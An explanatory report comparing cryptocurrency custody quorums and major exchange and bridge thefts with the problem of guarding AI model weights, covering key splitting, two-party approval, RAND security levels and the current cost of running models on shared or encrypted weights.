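# What cryptocurrency custody failures do and do not teach about guarding AI model weights

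## What does a quorum protect in a cryptocurrency wallet, and what would it protect in an AI company?

A quorum is the smallest number of people or devices that must act together before a sensitive operation can go ahead. Engineers write it as t-of-n, so a 3-of-5 quorum requires any three of the five holders. Custodians, the firms that keep cryptocurrency for others, use quorums because they guard a short secret number, and one person able to use it alone can empty an account. Companies that train advanced AI models guard a much larger secret, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and they could also require a quorum for access to it.

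Rivas (2025), in *State of the Art of Private Key Security in Blockchain Ops*, puts thefts from exchanges and other cryptocurrency platforms at more than $5 billion in recent years. The exchange Bybit alone lost more than $1.4 billion within seconds. How much an AI company can learn from these losses depends on what the quorum did in the wallet and whether it would do the same for a model.

### Signing keys

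A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in sync. Each account has two numbers, a signing key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software calculates the public key from the signing key, and no one has a practical way to reverse the calculation. To make a payment, the owner's software combines the signing key with the details of the transfer to produce a third number, the signature. Any computer on the network can then use the public key to check that the signature matches that exact transfer.

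A valid signature is enough to move the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. No bank clerk reviews the transfer, and the network does not check the sender's identity or where the request came from.

Whoever can *use* the key therefore controls the money, and that is a slightly wider group than the people who possess it. At a typical custodian, software called the signing service receives transfer requests and gets them signed. Rivas points out that this software may never have the key in readable form, because special hardware can hold the key and do the signing. The software only needs permission to request signatures. A thief who takes over the signing service gains that permission and doesn't need to steal the key. Rivas also advises clients who use an outside custodian to guard the access codes for instructing it as closely as the keys, since the codes carry much the same power.

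Custodians limit the damage by dividing the money between hot wallets and cold storage. A hot wallet keeps its key online and pays out withdrawals all day, often with no human involved. Cold storage holds the larger reserves, where quorums matter most. Its keys stay offline, sometimes on machines with no network connection, so someone has to step in physically before a payment can go out.

### Model weights

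Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on defending weights because they contain the result of everything else a developer pays for: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and, by RAND's account, needs only two things besides the stolen file to run the model. One is hardware, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) of output. The other is the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, which a thief might infer from the file itself.

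Lost revenue is only part of the harm from stolen weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says stolen weights could let people use a model without the protections of its normal service, such as the filters that block help with chemical or biological weapons. A thief can also remove the model's own caution through further training. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, makes this point and treats it as a greater harm than the loss of intellectual property. None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

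Model weights have already leaked. RAND cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model that appeared in early 2024, and counted at least one of these leaks, perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then at the frontier.

### Three ways to require several people

The most direct method is multisignature, in which each holder has their own complete signing key and the wallet accepts a transfer only with enough valid signatures. Bitcoin supports this in the network's own rules. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, developers have to write the rule into a small program that is stored on the ledger and holds the money, and a fault in that program can let an attacker bypass the quorum. Multisignature is strong because the network enforces the count, so an intruder inside the custodian's offices cannot switch off the requirement.

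A second method starts from one key and splits it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of doing so in 1979, and it rests on school geometry: two points fix a straight line, while one point leaves it free to swing. Suppose the secret is 37 and the owner wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. The owner's software picks a random number, say 12, and forms the line

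f(x) = 37 + 12x (modulo 101).

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder receives the height at some other point, and these heights are the key shares:

f(1) = 49, f(2) = 61, f(3) = 73.

A line rises by the same amount at every step, so the first two holders can subtract that amount from 49 to get 49 − (61 − 49) = 37. The second and third holders can calculate 3 × 61 − 2 × 73 = 37, and the first and third can calculate (3 × 49 − 73) / 2 = 37.

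"Modulo 101" means that the numbers wrap round to 0 after 100, like the hours on a clock. None of the three shares is large enough to wrap, but the possibility of wrapping makes a single share worthless. A share of 49, for example, fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 44, but it also fits a secret of 90 with a slope of 60, because 90 + 60 = 150, which wraps round to 49. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and the software picked the slope at random, so the holder learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Without wrapping, a holder of 49 who knew that the slope was positive would also know that the secret was below 49.

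Real keys are far larger, so the real method uses a far larger prime number in place of 101. For a bigger quorum it replaces the line with a curve that needs more points to pin it down. A 3-of-5 split uses a parabola, and in general a t-of-n split uses

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (modulo p),

where s is the secret, p is the prime and the other coefficients are random.

The owner can also issue new shares without changing the secret, which is useful when a holder leaves. Adding a line that passes through zero, such as 5x, turns the shares into 54, 71 and 88, and 2 × 54 − 71 is still 37. An old share no longer works with a new one, because 2 × 49 − 71 gives 27 instead of 37. But two old shares still give 37, so the scheme depends on the remaining holders deleting their old shares.

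To use a secret split with Shamir's method, somebody has to put it back together, and during that time the whole key sits in one machine. The third method, MPC (multi-party computation) signing, avoids this. Each holder computes with their own share, and the results combine into one ordinary signature without the key ever existing in one place. Fireblocks, a company that sells such a system, puts a share in an app on each approver's phone. For hot wallets, where nobody is available to approve each payment, it offers an automatic co-signer, so one of the "holders" in an MPC quorum may be a program. The drawback, according to Rivas, is that the blockchain receives only the finished signature and cannot enforce any policy about who contributed to it.

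### A quorum over an encrypted file

No ledger checks signatures for model weights, so multisignature does not carry over directly. A developer can still use the second method. The developer encrypts the weight file with a random key, which makes the file unreadable without that key, then splits the key into shares, gives them to separate holders and destroys the original key. Splitting the key takes far less storage than splitting the file, because a Shamir share is as large as the secret it comes from. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024, whereas a 256-bit decryption key takes up 32 bytes.

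To run the model, someone sends the holders a request that names a particular machine or cluster. The holders check the request, and each one who agrees sends a share of the key, encrypted so that only that machine can read it. Once enough shares have arrived, the machine rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory.

The holders need a way to verify that the machine is what it is supposed to be. Attestation provides one by having the hardware sign a statement of exactly which code it is running. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, already has a similar requirement for running encrypted models. The model key is released only after fresh evidence about the processor, the graphics chips and the software matches a set policy. A computer does this check without a human quorum, but there is no obvious obstacle to requiring both.

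A quorum of this kind would protect the weights well in storage or in transit. Someone who steals a backup disk, intercepts a transfer between data centres or takes over one administrator's account would get a file they cannot open. The quorum would do much less for a model in service. A wallet's quorum signs each payment separately, for one sum going to one address. The holders of a weight key act once, when a machine starts up, and the machine can then answer requests for weeks with the weights decrypted in its memory. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be online nearly all the time, so at any given moment the copies that matter most would have already been decrypted with the quorum's approval.

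Splitting a key also creates a risk of losing it. A 3-of-5 quorum still works after two shares are lost. If a third is lost, nobody can open the file, and the developer must retrain the model unless another copy exists. RAND accepts this kind of risk at its highest security level, where it wants no recovery route for any key that protects weights, so losing a key means losing the data.

### Approval without a split key

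Custodians also use a weaker arrangement that looks much the same to the people taking part. A program stores the rules and a list of approvers, and when enough of them approve a transfer, it has a single key sign it. Rivas considers these approval policies less secure by design than the other methods, because the module that can use the key is a single point of compromise. The arrangement remains in use because it can apply different limits to different payments and connect to a company's ordinary login system. Rivas suggests combining it with a quorum that the blockchain enforces.

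In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody at an AI laboratory should have standing access to critical systems, and that staff should ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. By May 2025 it had such a system in place for weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to authorise the request. The permission later expires automatically. Anthropic calls this two-party control and says it makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

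Requiring two people to approve the release of a decryption key seems to give some of the same protection as a 2-of-3 split key, since two people have to agree and a stolen password is no longer enough. The two arrangements differ when an attacker targets the approval system itself. If a key management system holds the complete decryption key and software decides when to release it, an intruder who can change the software, forge an approval or read the key directly needs neither person. With a split key, the same intruder still lacks the shares. RAND raises a version of this problem when it asks for two approvals on changes to sensitive code. It says it is critical that nobody can bypass the rule by forcing a change through, reaching the files another way or exploiting a bug. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

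Anthropic said its 2025 standard was meant to stop outside criminals and "basic" insiders, those without access to the systems that process weights. It did not cover insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and these are the employees who use two-party control. Two-party control therefore makes theft harder for a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop one.

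Software approval records a reason for each request and can let a permission expire, neither of which a key share can do alone. A developer that split its decryption key would probably want to keep the approval system.

### What developers use, and what others propose

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that most people in this field now use. It has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacker it should be able to stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it. The table lists only the measures closest to a quorum or a key.

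| Level | Attacker | Measures on keys and copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of at least 128 bits; a log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Encryption of at least 256 bits; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy; no more than 20 people able to make copies |
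| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key that a secure enclave generates and never lets out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No recovery route for a lost key; nobody alone with the system |

At SL3, RAND emphasises who may copy the file and who has to agree. At SL4, it keeps the key in a secure enclave, an area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine is meant to be unable to read. If the key never leaves the enclave, people can't hold it or split it, but a quorum could still decide which enclaves receive the weights. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach for anyone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for that level, allows dual authorisation through either a cryptographic split or an approval workflow.

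Where developers stand on this scale is partly guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with some well below that, and noted that none of this was public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, promises to keep or improve its 2025 protections. It also says that some more dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research, would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

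No AI developer is publicly known to split the decryption key for its weights cryptographically. One vendor, private.me, offers to split the weights themselves among several storage sites, with a quorum of sites needed to rebuild them, but the offer doesn't show that anyone uses it. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence that no developer splits its key, because RAND advises developers at SL4 and above to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, and a company that did so might not disclose it. Published safety policies do little to settle the question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the policies were often worded too vaguely to show whether a company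 had kept its commitments.

### Where the two settings part

Even if an AI developer did everything a careful custodian does, guarding weights would still differ from custody in three ways. A lesson from custody is useful for weights only if it holds despite those differences.

The holders of a split signing key can sign without ever putting the key together, because a signature is a small calculation on one number. A language model uses an enormous number of weights for every word it produces, and in present practice a machine has to hold those weights in readable form while the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a constraint on hardware design. An AI developer can therefore keep the weights split only until somebody wants to use the model, whereas a custodian can keep a key split for its whole life.

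Theft of weights is also harder for the victim to notice than theft of cryptocurrency. Stolen cryptocurrency leaves the wallet, and the transfer appears on a public ledger. A thief who steals weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep serving customers without knowing about the theft. It finds out only if it catches the copying or the model turns up somewhere else. This difficulty is one reason Anthropic has begun to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold its weights.

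After a cryptocurrency theft, the coins remain on the ledger, so investigators can follow them, and sometimes the issuer of a token can freeze it before the thief cashes out. Nobody can freeze stolen model weights on the thief's disk. Changing the decryption key afterwards protects the developer's own copies, but not a copy the thief has already decrypted.

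## How was money stolen from wallets that needed several approvals?

Requiring several approvals stops a thief who has too few signing keys, but it does much less against one who collects enough keys, tricks the real holders into signing, or takes over the software that requests their signatures. The table lists five large thefts in which attackers got past this requirement in one of these ways. No investigator has publicly reported that any of these thieves broke the cryptography.

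| Theft | Approximate loss | Quorum | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | $620 million | 5-of-9 | Control of four signers, and a signature from a fifth |
| Harmony, June 2022 | $100 million | 2-of-5 | Enough signing keys |
| Multichain, July 2023 | $125 million | MPC signing | Probably access to the servers that held the shares |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Three signers | Genuine signatures on a disguised instruction |
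| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | MPC signing on at least one wallet | Use of the signing service |

### Enough keys to meet the quorum

Ronin and Harmony each lost money from a bridge, a service that lets people use coins from one blockchain on another. A customer deposits coins in the bridge's wallet on the first chain and receives matching tokens on the second. When the customer returns the tokens, the bridge releases the coins. The wallet holds all customers' deposits together, so anyone who can authorise a release can take everything in it.

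Ronin handled money for players of *Axie Infinity*, a game made by Sky Mavis. Nine computers, called validators, monitored withdrawal requests, and the program that held the coins on Ethereum paid out once five validators had signed. On 23 March 2022 an attacker presented five valid signatures for each of two withdrawals that no customer had requested. The attacker took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Sky Mavis did not notice for six days.

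The attacker had entered the company's network by deceiving an employee. The news site The Block later reported that the bait was a fake job offer sent to a senior engineer. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself, so this intrusion gave the attacker four of the five signatures needed. The fifth came from a validator that belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. Sky Mavis still had an old approval to obtain signatures from that validator, and the attacker used it. The attacker therefore got all five signatures by breaking into only one company, and needed only access to a service to get one of them.

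The program on Ethereum worked correctly throughout, since all five signatures were valid.

Harmony's Horizon bridge, which needed only two of five signatures to approve a transfer, lost about $100 million on 23 June 2022. According to the company, it had encrypted each key twice, with a passphrase and with a key management service, and no single machine could read more than one key. The attacker still decrypted enough keys to sign.

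Encrypting a stored key gives less protection when the key is in constant use. A bridge signs withdrawals at all hours, so its servers must be able to decrypt their keys without waiting for a person. An intruder who controls such a server can usually decrypt them too. After the theft, Harmony raised its requirement to four signatures out of five, which forces an attacker to compromise more keys. But Ronin had required five signatures, and this did little good because one company could produce all five. The FBI attributed both thefts to the Lazarus Group, a name for hackers who work for the North Korean state.

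### Signers who approved something else

The attackers who robbed Bybit tricked its signers into approving a malicious instruction, so they did not need to steal any keys. On 21 February 2025, three signers at the exchange approved what looked like a routine transfer out of cold storage. They had prepared it on a website run by Safe, the company behind their multisignature wallet. The attackers had got into Safe's systems through a developer's computer and altered the site so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent a different instruction to the signers' devices. Those devices kept the keys offline, as they should, but showed the instruction in a form the signers could not easily read. The instruction replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the attackers had written, which they used to empty the wallet of about $1.5 billion.

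The three signatures were genuine and came from the right people. Requiring five signatures probably wouldn't have prevented the theft either if all five signers had relied on the same website.

### All the shares in one person's account

Multichain ran bridges between many blockchains. It controlled the wallets behind them with MPC signing, with the key shares spread across a group of servers. On 6 and 7 July 2023, about $125 million left these wallets without any request from customers.

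A week later, the company's remaining staff said publicly that Chinese police had taken the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. All the servers that held key shares were running in his personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in to it. The staff could not repair the service while he was away, or stop whoever moved the money in July.

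Nobody has established publicly who that was. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought an insider might have been responsible. The staff's description explains how the theft was possible without any flaw in the cryptography. Whoever administers a cloud account can normally reach every server in it, and then copy the key shares or make the servers sign transactions. Splitting the key among more servers would have added no protection if they all ran in the same account.

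Multichain's customers would have struggled to find this out in advance. Anyone could look up Ronin's validators and the number of signatures it required, because a program on the ledger enforced the rule. But an MPC wallet looks like an ordinary account with one key, so its customers have to take the company's word for how many shares exist and who holds them.

### Binance, October 2026

The Binance theft is the largest of the five and the most useful for comparison with model weights, because the attackers appear not to have taken the key shares. Binance's initial report (2026) put the loss at about $6.34 billion. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports a slightly higher loss, spread over ten blockchains, and describes the theft as the largest in cryptocurrency on record.

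The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Investigators had already linked the group to the Bybit theft (Daily Pioneer, *FBI blames North Korean hackers for biggest crypto heist in history*). North Korea denies responsibility.

The attackers spent five months preparing, starting in June. An engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems used a search engine to look for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the laptop and changed the related credentials. These sensible steps seem to have ended the attackers' access to that machine, but the attackers still knew what the engineer did and which colleagues worked on the wallets.

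In September they approached another engineer, whose profile on a recruitment platform mentioned his work at Binance. A supposed project director arranged interviews for him with a company that did not exist. The first was a live video call with someone posing as a recruiter, who shared a social media account filled with personal photos and videos. After a later interview with the "chief executive", he received a coding test to download, which contained malware. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, notes that the engineer was looking for a new job at the time, which would have made the approach more believable.

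Binance was guarding against this sort of deception. It says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, including other fake interviews and tampered developer tools, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

On 20 October the attackers used the computer of the engineer they had fooled, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Binance has not explained publicly how they misused the tool, and it is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot copy the method. It is therefore hard to say how much the tool mattered beyond helping the attackers reach the developers' systems. Nothing Binance has published suggests that the tool acted on its own initiative.

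Nine days later, Constantin writes, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service. The script made the service sign transfers outside the normal withdrawal process.

Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP. Other hot wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP. (XRP, SOL and OP are the currencies or tokens of three smaller networks.) Binance's staff then received an internal alert about large transfers and began to investigate. While they were investigating, the attackers took 18,270 bitcoin.

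The attackers used a more elaborate method for part of the money on Ethereum. Since 2025, a feature called EIP-7702 has let the owner of an Ethereum account give a program permission to act for the account. The owner signs once, and the program can then move money without a new signature for each payment. The attackers wanted their own program to have this standing approval for a large hot wallet, labelled Binance 14 on public records.

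*How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) reconstructs this part from the ledger. A permission is valid only if it contains the account's current transaction count, and that count changes constantly on a busy hot wallet. So the attackers had the wallet's key sign 50 permissions with different counts and submitted them together at 20:20:59, and one matched. From 20:24:23, their program paid out 167,464 ether and 1.62 billion USDT, another token worth one dollar, and drew 823 million USDC through another Binance wallet. The attackers had rehearsed on three test wallets.

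The attackers could have carried out the theft without the permission. At 20:24:47 they took about 28,000 ether and eight kinds of token from another wallet, Binance 16, using ordinary signed transfers. They also used ordinary transfers on Base, Arbitrum and several other networks. Tomlin concludes that they used the permission mainly for convenience.

All these transfers appear to have started within about 20 minutes. They were worth about $4.7 billion, or three-quarters of the total loss, at prices of roughly $77,000 for a bitcoin and $2,230 for an ether. Smaller transfers continued for hours, partly because Binance had difficulty revoking the permission. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

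Binance says the hot wallet with the malicious permission used MPC signing. The company has not disclosed how many key shares there were, how many were needed to sign, or whether its other hot wallets worked the same way.

Programs normally hold a hot wallet's key shares and act on requests from the signing service. According to Binance, the attackers sent their requests through that service and received valid signatures. The MPC quorum prevented any single machine from signing alone, but it did not check whether a customer had asked for the withdrawal. Another part of the system had to do that, and the attackers' requests either avoided or passed that check. Binance is now reviewing which kinds of request its signing rules cover.

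**A leaked key or a hijacked service?** The day after the theft, outsiders could not rule out that the attackers had the key itself. The ledger showed that Binance 14's key had signed all 50 permissions, and Tomlin wrote that the attacker had been able to sign with it. A reader might reasonably have concluded that the key had leaked, but a hijacked signing service would have left the same signatures. According to a diagram in the article, the ledger could not show how the key had come to sign.

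Earlier that day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* had said the company had found no evidence of a leaked key. It attributed the incident to an engineer's compromised laptop, which had given the attacker access to a "service container", an isolated package in which a program runs on a server. The fuller report of 3 November gave the same explanation and identified the program as the signing service.

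The explanation that the attackers hijacked the signing service is better supported. TRM Labs also found that the evidence pointed to Binance's signing infrastructure. The attackers' behaviour fits this explanation too, though it is weaker evidence. Attackers using a hijacked service would expect to lose access once the victim reacted, so they would have good reason to get a standing approval first. They would have less need for one if they held the key, because they could keep signing no matter what the victim shut down. Binance cleared the approval at 00:10 on 30 October and saw no further thefts, although a thief with the key could have signed a new approval if there was still something worth taking.

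Binance has a motive to prefer this version, because it implies that the split key remained safe. Its report is also preliminary, and it has asked independent security firms to review the findings. But the public evidence so far can be explained without a leaked key. The changes Binance has announced so far also fit its account. They include tighter control of staff devices, stricter risk checks around the wallet services and better detection of unusual behaviour. If Binance believed that someone had extracted the key, it would also need to move its money to new wallets with new keys, and it has not listed that step.

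### When the mathematics does fail

MPC signing can fail mathematically, and a thief has profited from such a failure at least once.

Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a signature scheme called ECDSA. For every signature, the wallet's software picks a fresh random number k. It then publishes two numbers, r and s. It derives r from k by a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, and it chooses s so that

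s × k = h + r × d (modulo n).

Here d is the signing key, h is a number computed from the transfer's details, and n is a fixed prime. Anyone can find h, r and s from the ledger, but one equation isn't enough to work out either of the two unknowns, k and d.

The protection disappears if the software uses the same k twice. Suppose, with small numbers in place of real ones, that r is 2 in both signatures, that the first has h = 46 and s = 10, and that the second has h = 22 and s = 8. Then

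10k = 46 + 2d

8k = 22 + 2d.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2k = 24, so k = 12. Then 2d = 120 − 46 = 74, so the signing key is 37. This works no matter how many shares the owner had split the key into, because the calculation uses only public information.

Multichain, then called Anyswap, made this mistake in July 2021, two years before it collapsed. Its MPC system produced two signatures with the same r value. Someone noticed, calculated the key and took about $7.9 million without needing an insider, malware or access to the servers.

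In August 2023 two teams disclosed subtler flaws. In MPC signing, neither d nor k may ever exist in one place, yet the signature depends on their product. The holders therefore exchange encrypted numbers that the recipient can use in calculations without decrypting them. A dishonest holder who chose a defective encryption key or sent a number outside the permitted range could learn something about another holder's share from the reply. To prevent this, the protocols require each holder to prove that it has followed the rules. These proofs are complicated, and developers can get them wrong or leave them out.

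Fireblocks, a wallet company, published a set of such flaws under the name BitForge. One group affected software based on two widely used protocols, GG18 and GG20. The software lacked a check on the holders' encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled one holder could supply a malicious key and, in some versions, extract the other holders' shares after as few as 16 signatures.

Another BitForge flaw affected software based on Yehuda Lindell's 2017 two-holder protocol. The protocol's security proof assumes that the holders stop after a failed signature, but some wallets tried again. Each attempt could reveal one bit of the key, so an attacker could recover a 256-bit key in 256 attempts. Fireblocks said the flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers, including Coinbase, Zengo and Binance. Fireblocks competes with some of these companies, but the companies it named fixed the flaws.

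The security firm Verichains presented the other set, TSSHOCK, at the Black Hat conference the same week. The attacks exploited weak versions of the proofs in several open-source libraries for MPC signing. One dishonest holder could recover the complete key, in some cases after a single signing session, without the other holders noticing anything unusual.

Both disclosures described flaws through which one dishonest holder in a 3-of-5 wallet could obtain the power of three, which a quorum should make impossible. Neither Fireblocks nor Verichains reported a theft that used the attacks it had disclosed. Perhaps the disclosures came in time, and perhaps thieves had easier options. To use either attack, an outsider first had to take over one of the holders, and an attacker that far inside a company may well be able to reach the signing service instead.

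The five thefts in the table cost about $8.7 billion in total, compared with about $8 million for the repeated k at Anyswap. The comparison is rough because it covers only well-known cases, and because a thief who extracted a key through a flaw in the protocol would leave the same valid signatures on the ledger as one who stole it from a server. Some thefts that companies have blamed on stolen keys could therefore have had a mathematical cause. But in most of the large losses, there is good evidence that the attackers obtained valid approvals through the people, computers and accounts around the quorum, without breaking its mathematics.

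## Why can a signing key stay split when model weights cannot?

MPC signing is practical because a signature takes only a few steps of arithmetic, most of which the holders can do separately. A language model does billions of multiplications for every word it produces, interspersed with other calculations that are hard to do on shares. Researchers have run small models on shares, but far too slowly for a company that serves a large model to customers.

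### Signing with shares

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the Schnorr signature, which Bitcoin has accepted alongside ECDSA since 2021. The signer's software picks a fresh random number k and calculates

s = k + e × x (modulo q),

where x is the signing key and q is a fixed prime. The number e is public. Anyone can calculate it from the transfer's details and from a second value, which depends on k but doesn't reveal it. The signature consists of that second value and s.

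Suppose that q is 101 and that three holders have the key 37 in pieces of 12, 20 and 5. Each holder picks a random number of their own, say 10, 15 and 25, so k is 50, although nobody needs to add it up. If e comes to 7, the holders calculate

10 + 7 × 12 = 94

15 + 7 × 20 = 155, which wraps round to 54

25 + 7 × 5 = 60.

The three results add up to 208, which wraps round to 6. Someone with the whole key would have produced the same signature, because 50 + 7 × 37 = 309, which also wraps round to 6.

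This works because each holder only multiplies their own piece by a public number, and multiplying the pieces by 7 before adding them gives the same answer as adding them first and then multiplying. Sending 94 to the others doesn't reveal the holder's piece, because the random 10 hides the 12. Real protocols also guard against a dishonest holder who chooses their random number based on everyone else's.

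This example needs all three holders, but the method also works with a smaller quorum. In the 2-of-3 split described earlier, the first two holders had shares of 49 and 61, and the key was 2 × 49 − 61. The first holder can sign with 98 and the second with −61, which wraps round to 40. Since 98 and 40 add up to 138, or 37 after wrapping, the two holders can sign as if they had split the key by simple addition.

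ECDSA needs the more elaborate exchange of encrypted numbers described earlier, because its formula multiplies one secret by another.

### Running a model on shares

Multiplying one secret by another also makes a model hard to run on shares. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes the work for Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. For each token, the computer multiplies 257 large tables of weights by lists of numbers, one table after another. Nearly every weight is used in a multiplication, so each token requires about 32 billion multiplications.

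Suppose a developer splits the weights between two servers. If the user's question is public, the first table of weights is no harder to compute with than a split Schnorr key, because each server multiplies its share of the weights by public numbers. But the servers have to keep the results split, because anyone who saw a table's inputs and outputs for enough different questions could work out its weights by solving linear equations. So from the second table onwards, both the weights and the numbers they multiply are secret.

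If one secret is a₁ + a₂ and the other is b₁ + b₂, their product includes a₁ × b₂, and neither server has both of those numbers. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. Say the servers want to multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 9, and they already hold shares of two random numbers, 4 and 3, and of their product, 12. They reveal only the differences 6 − 4 = 2 and 9 − 3 = 6, which tell nobody anything as long as the random numbers stay secret and the servers never reuse them. Then

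6 × 9 = 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 6 × 4 + 12 = 54.

Every term on the right is public, a secret that the servers hold in shares, or a public number times such a secret. Each server can therefore calculate its share of 54 on its own, much as the Schnorr signers did. The servers can handle a whole table in one exchange of messages, so the multiplications are manageable.

The steps between the tables are harder to compute this way. One simple step replaces negative numbers with zero. Working modulo 101, two servers might hold the number 5 as 60 and 46, which add up to 106. They might hold −5 as 60 and 36, which add up to 96, the same as −5. The first server holds 60 in both cases, so it cannot determine the sign from its number alone. To apply the rule without revealing the number, the servers have to exchange several rounds of messages. Current models also use exponentials, division and square roots,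 which take even more work.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running models on split or encrypted data. When a model runs on an ordinary computer, the multiplications take most of the time. In these systems, the steps between the multiplications usually take most of the time, although the multiplications also become slower if the weights themselves are split.

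### What it costs today

Running a model on shares has become much faster in three years. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, published in 2023, was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under MPC, and it took about five minutes per token. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) processed 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in 10.6 seconds on two servers with one graphics chip each.

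That time doesn't include preparation. Before each run, a trusted dealer has to produce 160 gigabytes of random material that the servers can use only once. Anyone who combined the dealer's random numbers with the servers' messages could read the hidden values, so the dealer must be protected too. Independent holders would probably want their servers in different places, which would slow each run. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base, a much smaller model, and estimated 9.9 seconds if the servers communicated over a long-distance network.

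Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids the messages by letting one machine calculate on encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. In principle, the holders could keep the decryption key in shares, let a machine run the model on encrypted weights, and have a quorum jointly decrypt only the answers.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. The kind of FHE that researchers use for language models can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so programmers must approximate every other function using those operations. Each multiplication also uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, which has to be restored by a slow process called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports using 5,890 bootstraps to process one 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B.

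*TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) presents software that automatically divides the work among several graphics chips, and it completed the same task in 21.6 seconds on eight chips. The paper notes that the developers of an earlier system, Sylph, had reported 20 seconds with a program written specially for several chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reports a time of about six minutes on a single chip. These times cover only the prompt, which the model has to process before it can begin to answer. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026), generating the answer took just under 100 seconds per token, so a 100-word reply would take more than three hours.

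The table gives results for Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion weights. All the chips are made by NVIDIA.

| Source | Method | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | No encryption | 128-token prompt | One B200 | 0.02 s |
| Ma and colleagues | MPC | 64-token prompt | Two RTX PRO 6000 | 10.6 s, plus 6.6 s of preparation |
| You and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
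| You and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | Eight H100 | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | Eight B200 | 43 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | One B200 | 241 s |
| Fan and colleagues | FHE | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 s |
| Yu and colleagues | FHE | Each token of the answer | One A100 | Just under 100 s |

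The rows are only roughly comparable because the teams used different approximations and assumptions. Das and colleagues checked 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one whose published results were directly comparable.

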